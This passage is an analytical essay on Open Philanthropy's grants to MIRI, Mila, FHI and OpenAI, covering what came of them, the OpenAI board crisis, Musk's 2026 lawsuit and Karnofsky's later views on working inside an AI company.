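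This was in tension with the test Open Philanthropy had set in 2016, because secrecy makes research harder to evaluate. Open Philanthropy still increased its funding. In 2019 it recommended $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 a further $7,703,750. It left the size of both grants to the combined judgement of a committee on effective altruism grants. Each time, it said that it saw the pros and cons much as before (for example, in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2020). The four grants totalled about $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for the next two years, more than the half that Open Philanthropy had preferred in 2017.

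Eight months after the 2020 grant, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

He was talking about the research begun in 2017, not logical induction, so the failure doesn't show that the enthusiastic reviewer was wrong. But it does show a risk of general support. Open Philanthropy had increased its funding because of one result, and MIRI then put its largest effort into different work that outsiders could not inspect.

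MIRI changed direction again in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would still do some research but would prioritize policy and communications, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One of his colleagues dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength. The public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, which Bourgon partly credited to statements by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks.

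In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and raised just over $1.8 million towards a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). It was still campaigning in October 2026, when it updated a memo of Chinese statements supporting international cooperation on AI. The grants have not so far succeeded as a bet on technical research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also expected MIRI to do good in ways that were hard to predict, and its campaign may prove to be an example. But the campaign depends on communication, which Open Philanthropy had listed among MIRI's weaknesses.

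### Mila: paying for students

Open Philanthropy had no such doubts about Bengio's ability. It considered his group one of the best university deep learning laboratories, and many of the most talented young researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or companies. If some of them learned to take safety seriously in Montreal, they would carry that interest with them. Open Philanthropy saw Bengio as one of the people best placed to bring new researchers into the field.

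The grant was $2.4 million over four years. Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University received $800,000. Bengio had said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for safety research, Pineau and Precup had estimated $200,000 a year between them, and Open Philanthropy agreed to pay both amounts in full.

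Mila already had plenty of money, so the grant was unlikely to determine how much research its members did. Its value depended on whether it changed what they worked on. Yet Open Philanthropy let Bengio choose his projects, provided they concerned AI safety, and wanted his students to explore their own ideas. Some of its advisers had reservations about his research plan. Open Philanthropy was not very worried, because it expected researchers in a new field to disagree and thought the grant would be worthwhile even if he followed the plan exactly.

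Open Philanthropy planned to decide in 2020 whether to renew the grant. Renewal was likely if the research was going well and the two sides better understood each other's views on why it mattered. It was unlikely if Bengio spent half or more of the money on work that Open Philanthropy did not find promising. This test was more precise than the one for MIRI, but it measured the quality of the research and not how many students went into safety, which was the main reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy funded another AI project at Mila, with Muehlhauser as the investigator, but it looks like a separate project rather than a renewal.

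Bengio later became one of the best-known scientists to warn about advanced AI. The grant probably did not cause his change of mind, because he has said that his views changed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, by which time the money should have run out. The grant may have made the subject more familiar to him and his students.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build what he calls "Scientist AI". Such a system would try to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could check whether actions proposed by other AI systems were dangerous. Open Philanthropy, which in 2017 had paid Bengio mainly to interest other people in safety, was among the first funders of his own safety programme, along with the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences.

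### FHI: paying for time to think

Open Philanthropy's support for FHI relied heavily on Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, considered Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. Open Philanthropy (2017) knew of no other group with a similar focus and record. FHI also worked with DeepMind on technical safety research.

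Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 ($1,995,425 at the time) in general support for FHI. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. This was a sensible use of the money because FHI relied mostly on academic grants, which arrived irregularly, and spent about £1 million a year. With a year's costs in reserve, it could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between grants.

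Beckstead hoped the money would increase Bostrom's output, but this was the weakest part of the case for the grant. Bostrom already had funding for his own work, and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Open Philanthropy therefore warned that extra money might bring sharply diminishing returns. It also noted FHI's limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology and its lack of policy experience.

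In July 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI a second grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, it was worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, about eight times the 2017 grant, and part of it depended on FHI finding suitable people to hire. The largest portions paid for a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff working on biosecurity and AI governance. These programmes had their own leaders, which partly addressed the concern about Bostrom. In 2021 Open Philanthropy added $3,121,861 for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers.

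By FHI's account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money starting in 2020, and later decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its reserves had protected it against gaps between grants, but they could not help when the faculty would not let it hire. Open Philanthropy had not mentioned the university in the reservations it published in 2017.

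Some of FHI's work survived. Its AI governance programme, which the 2017 grant had helped fund, left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre studies policy, the area in which Open Philanthropy had thought FHI lacked experience.

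## What critics said of the OpenAI grant, and what the evidence shows

### Did the money speed up OpenAI?

Within weeks of the announcement, Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that $30 million was too little to explain the board seat, since OpenAI's backers had already pledged $1 billion. He reasoned that a laboratory with so much money must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. He thought Open Philanthropy gave up far more by lending that support than by giving the money.

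A commenter pointed out that pledged money may not yet be available, so $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then be scaling up an organisation whose mission, in his view, increased the risk from AI.

Other commenters offered more innocent explanations. For example, OpenAI might have been happy to give the seat away but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse other organisations. Hoffman thought there was probably some truth in that. One commenter also pointed out that his dilemma depended on a prior judgement of OpenAI, because supporting it was a mistake at any price if it made catastrophe more likely. That is correct, but the price still helps us estimate how much difference the grant made.

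Most of the billion dollars never arrived. According to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, OpenAI received about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2021. OpenAI gave a similar total in March 2024, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The grant was therefore more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI, and up to a third of those from donors other than Musk. If Good Ventures paid $10 million a year, as planned, the shares were as follows:

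| Year | Contributions to OpenAI | Grant's share of contributions | OpenAI's spending | Grant's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $33.2 million | 30% | $28.7 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | 20% | $51.5 million | 19% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | 30% | not comparable, after the creation of OpenAI LP | |

The money covered about four months of OpenAI's costs in 2017 and a little over two in 2018. OpenAI ended 2018 with net assets of $2.2 million, so without the first two payments it would have been almost $18 million short unless it had spent less or raised more.

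Raising more money would have been hard. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk had cut off quarterly donations of $5 million after failing to get control of a proposed for-profit arm. OpenAI then hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, with Good Ventures among the major donors, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

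Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, wrote on the effective altruism forum that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. He thought it also possible that the other early donors would have given more. He put the chance that OpenAI would never have started at effectively zero, and he hoped the grant had slowed AI development rather than hastened it.

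Moskovitz has a stake in this answer, but part of it fits the record. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* includes notes from November 2017, eight months after the grant, in which Ilya Sutskever mildly preferred a for-profit but could also be happy at a nonprofit. With less money, he and the other founders might well have switched to a for-profit earlier. The missed target in 2018 is some evidence against the idea that other donors would have filled the gap.

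A sceptic replied to Moskovitz that research is a lottery in which more money buys more tickets. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a result impressive enough to attract huge investments. With $103 million, OpenAI would have about a 64% chance of at least one, and another $30 million would raise that to about 74%. The answer on the forum was that investors will back a laboratory on a good story and smaller results along the way, so OpenAI didn't need a breakthrough before its money ran out.

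The grant probably changed OpenAI's timetable by months at most. It was tiny beside Microsoft's investment between 2019 and 2023, which Bloomberg Government put at $13 billion. It is harder to say whether the grant sped OpenAI up or slowed it down. Without it, a shortage of money in 2018 might have brought in investors sooner, or it might have left OpenAI with worse terms and less to show them.

### What the board seat achieved

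Karnofsky defended the grant in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whichever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so people should not judge it simply by whether OpenAI has been good for the world.

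He gave no example of a decision he had influenced, and he may not be free to. Moskovitz was unsure what he could legally share. Another forum commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This is hearsay, and outsiders cannot check the main benefit that Open Philanthropy claimed for the grant.

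Critics cite one small piece of evidence against Karnofsky's oversight. In 2022, after he had left the board, someone raised the subject of agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Karnofsky replied that he had not signed one and did not know whether OpenAI used them. OpenAI did use them with departing staff, and a director responsible for safety and governance had good reason to find out whether former employees could speak freely.

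The hardest test of the board seat came in November 2023. Three directors had left that year, leaving six. On 17 November, four of them (Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

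Critics said this proved the seat was worth little, since the board could not remove Altman even when a majority wanted to. Defenders replied that for a few days prediction markets had shown a substantial chance of his staying out, and that if he had, nobody would call the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. If the seat did pass from Karnofsky to Toner, which nobody has confirmed, it gave her a decisive vote, because the directors would have split three to three with an ally of Altman in her place.

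However, a majority of the board was no longer enough. OpenAI had depended on donors in 2017, but by 2023 it depended on Microsoft and on employees with a financial stake in its success, and together they could make the board's decision unworkable. The safety-minded directors also lost their seats as a result of the attempt to remove Altman, which one forum commenter had worried about on 18 November, while Altman was still out.

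Toner and McCauley testified at the 2026 trial (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. The testimony makes it harder to dismiss Altman's firing as the product of one faction's view of AI risk, though Musk runs a competitor and his lawyers chose evidence that suited him.

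In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment research over four years. One reader thought this alone showed that the grant had paid off. Another replied that OpenAI's computing power would keep growing. If it grew fourfold every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 amount. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work.

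### Musk's lawsuit and the rights of donors

Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He argued that his $38 million had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Greg Brockman broke it by turning OpenAI into a business. He asked the court to remove both men, send as much as $134 billion to the nonprofit and reverse OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In that restructuring, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to investors, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

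OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury did not decide that question because it found, on 18 May 2026, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and said that substantial evidence supported the finding (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, SiliconANGLE also reported.

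The argument over the deadline matters to other donors. OpenAI said that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had been publicly known since 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until 2023, when a new Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove its limits on profits. The judge left this dispute to the jury, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

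Good Ventures would probably have had an even weaker claim. Its grant was general support, and Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created the for-profit in 2019, so Good Ventures could hardly say it found out about the for-profit later. The verdict leaves open whether a gift to a nonprofit laboratory obliges it to remain a nonprofit, and shows that donors can't count on a court much to decide that question afterwards.

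OpenAI can reply that its charity has done extremely well. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) calls the foundation the largest nonprofit in the United States. Its assets are worth about a thousand times what donors gave OpenAI. Altman testified that it was "wonderful" to have created such a large nonprofit with a role in protecting the technology (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). OpenAI has also promised that its mission will always guide safety decisions at the new corporation.

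But the wealth comes from the commercial success that the foundation is supposed to keep in check. Musk's lawyer said the foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mainly gave out grants. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a former safety employee, a director who had voted to fire Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggested in one day of testimony that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

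### What Open Philanthropy could have known

By 2024, some critics had turned from the grant to the people behind it. They argued that OpenAI was putting new capabilities ahead of safety, and that this was predictable because people rarely turn down great wealth and power. They concluded that nobody who had helped recommend the grant should make decisions about AI safety again, naming Karnofsky and Christiano. They said decision-makers would have nothing at stake if they faced no consequences.

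Defenders answered that a bad result doesn't prove a bad decision. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI to influence it, and the defenders said critics would have to show that this was obviously a poor bet in 2017. They also worried that leaders would learn to be timid if they lost their positions when a bold grant failed but nobody noticed the good grants they never made. One commenter suggested asking how the leaders had treated people who disagreed with them at the time.

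This is a good defence against calls to exclude people, but it doesn't show that the grant was sound. At least some of the danger was visible in advance. Hoffman warned in April 2017 that the grant might help an organisation that made AI more dangerous, and one participant in the later debate had been arguing since 2018 that incentives would defeat attempts to influence laboratories from inside. Another critic noted that Open Philanthropy's published case never discussed whether $30 million might speed up dangerous AI, which was a serious omission for a funder worried about having too little time.

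OpenAI's nonprofit status was some reassurance, but critics replied that nonprofits can also accumulate money and power, and that OpenAI had openly said it wanted to build the most powerful technology in the world. Open Philanthropy could have prepared for this risk by asking for a say in any change of legal structure or for the right to choose Karnofsky's successor, but it published no such terms.

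One critic suggested that the money could instead have funded an organisation of MIRI's size for about a decade. That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the money might only have funded more of the research that MIRI later gave up on. The OpenAI grant was reasonable in 2017 because influence over a leading laboratory could have been very valuable. The weakness was that Open Philanthropy did little, at least in public, to make that influence last.

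### Endorsement and personal ties

Hoffman expected the harm from the endorsement to come later. Within a year or so, he thought, people deciding where to work or donate would see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and safety groups such as MIRI, hear little criticism, and conclude that the whole field approved. One commenter doubted this, saying that she knew of nobody who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant, and that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted.

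In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman sent an email suggesting five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz, according to The Verge (2026). The email, released at the trial, supports Moskovitz's memory that Altman simply wanted him involved. It also fits Hoffman's theory, since well-known billionaires would offer reputation as well as advice.

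The endorsement may have mattered more than the cash if it led people to work at OpenAI. One of the grant's defenders guessed that employees motivated by effective altruism had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years. He still thought the grant was good, because some of those employees did safety research and the grant was not the reason most of them joined. Nobody has measured how many people the grant persuaded to work there. But if it caused even a small part of that speedup, the harm could easily outweigh anything the $30 million did directly.

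The personal ties raise a different problem, because general support pays salaries. OpenAI's tax filing shows that it paid Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's former housemate and future brother-in-law, $384,167 in 2018, which was normal for a senior researcher there and less than several colleagues earned. No public evidence shows that friendship decided the grant, but the ties did lead Karnofsky to give up his board seat.

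### Working inside an AI company

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded that July, he argued that some ways of reducing AI risks are open only to a company at the frontier. Such a company, he said, can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can also win recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on its rivals, and tell the world what its most powerful models do.

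Karnofsky now has less faith in unusual governance structures. He said that around 2020 he had been "kind of desperate" for something solid to do about AI, and rules that let a company sacrifice profit seemed hard to undo. He now thinks such structures can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash, though he still considers them worth trying. This is a notable change of mind for someone who recommended the $30 million grant partly to get a seat on the nonprofit's board.

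Karnofsky also told listeners not to trust him simply because he sounded sincere. His wife is Anthropic's president, and the interviewer put the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky said the concern about bias was legitimate and that people should judge his arguments on their merits.

Karnofsky's main argument is that leaving would achieve little, because too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down. If everyone who shared his fears withdrew, he argues, progress would slow only slightly and the least careful developers would gain. Critics of Anthropic worry that its efforts to stay at the frontier encourage the race, and that this could cancel out much or all of the good its research does. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic may not remain both commercially successful and attentive to safety.

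His argument is weaker for 2017, when there were far fewer leading laboratories. He accepts that development would have slowed much more if people like him had stayed away from AI ten years earlier, though he thinks still only moderately. He adds that the delay would have been worth less, because people concerned about the risks were doing little with the time they had. But Open Philanthropy was then trying to build a field of safety research, and a new field had a great deal to gain from a few more years.
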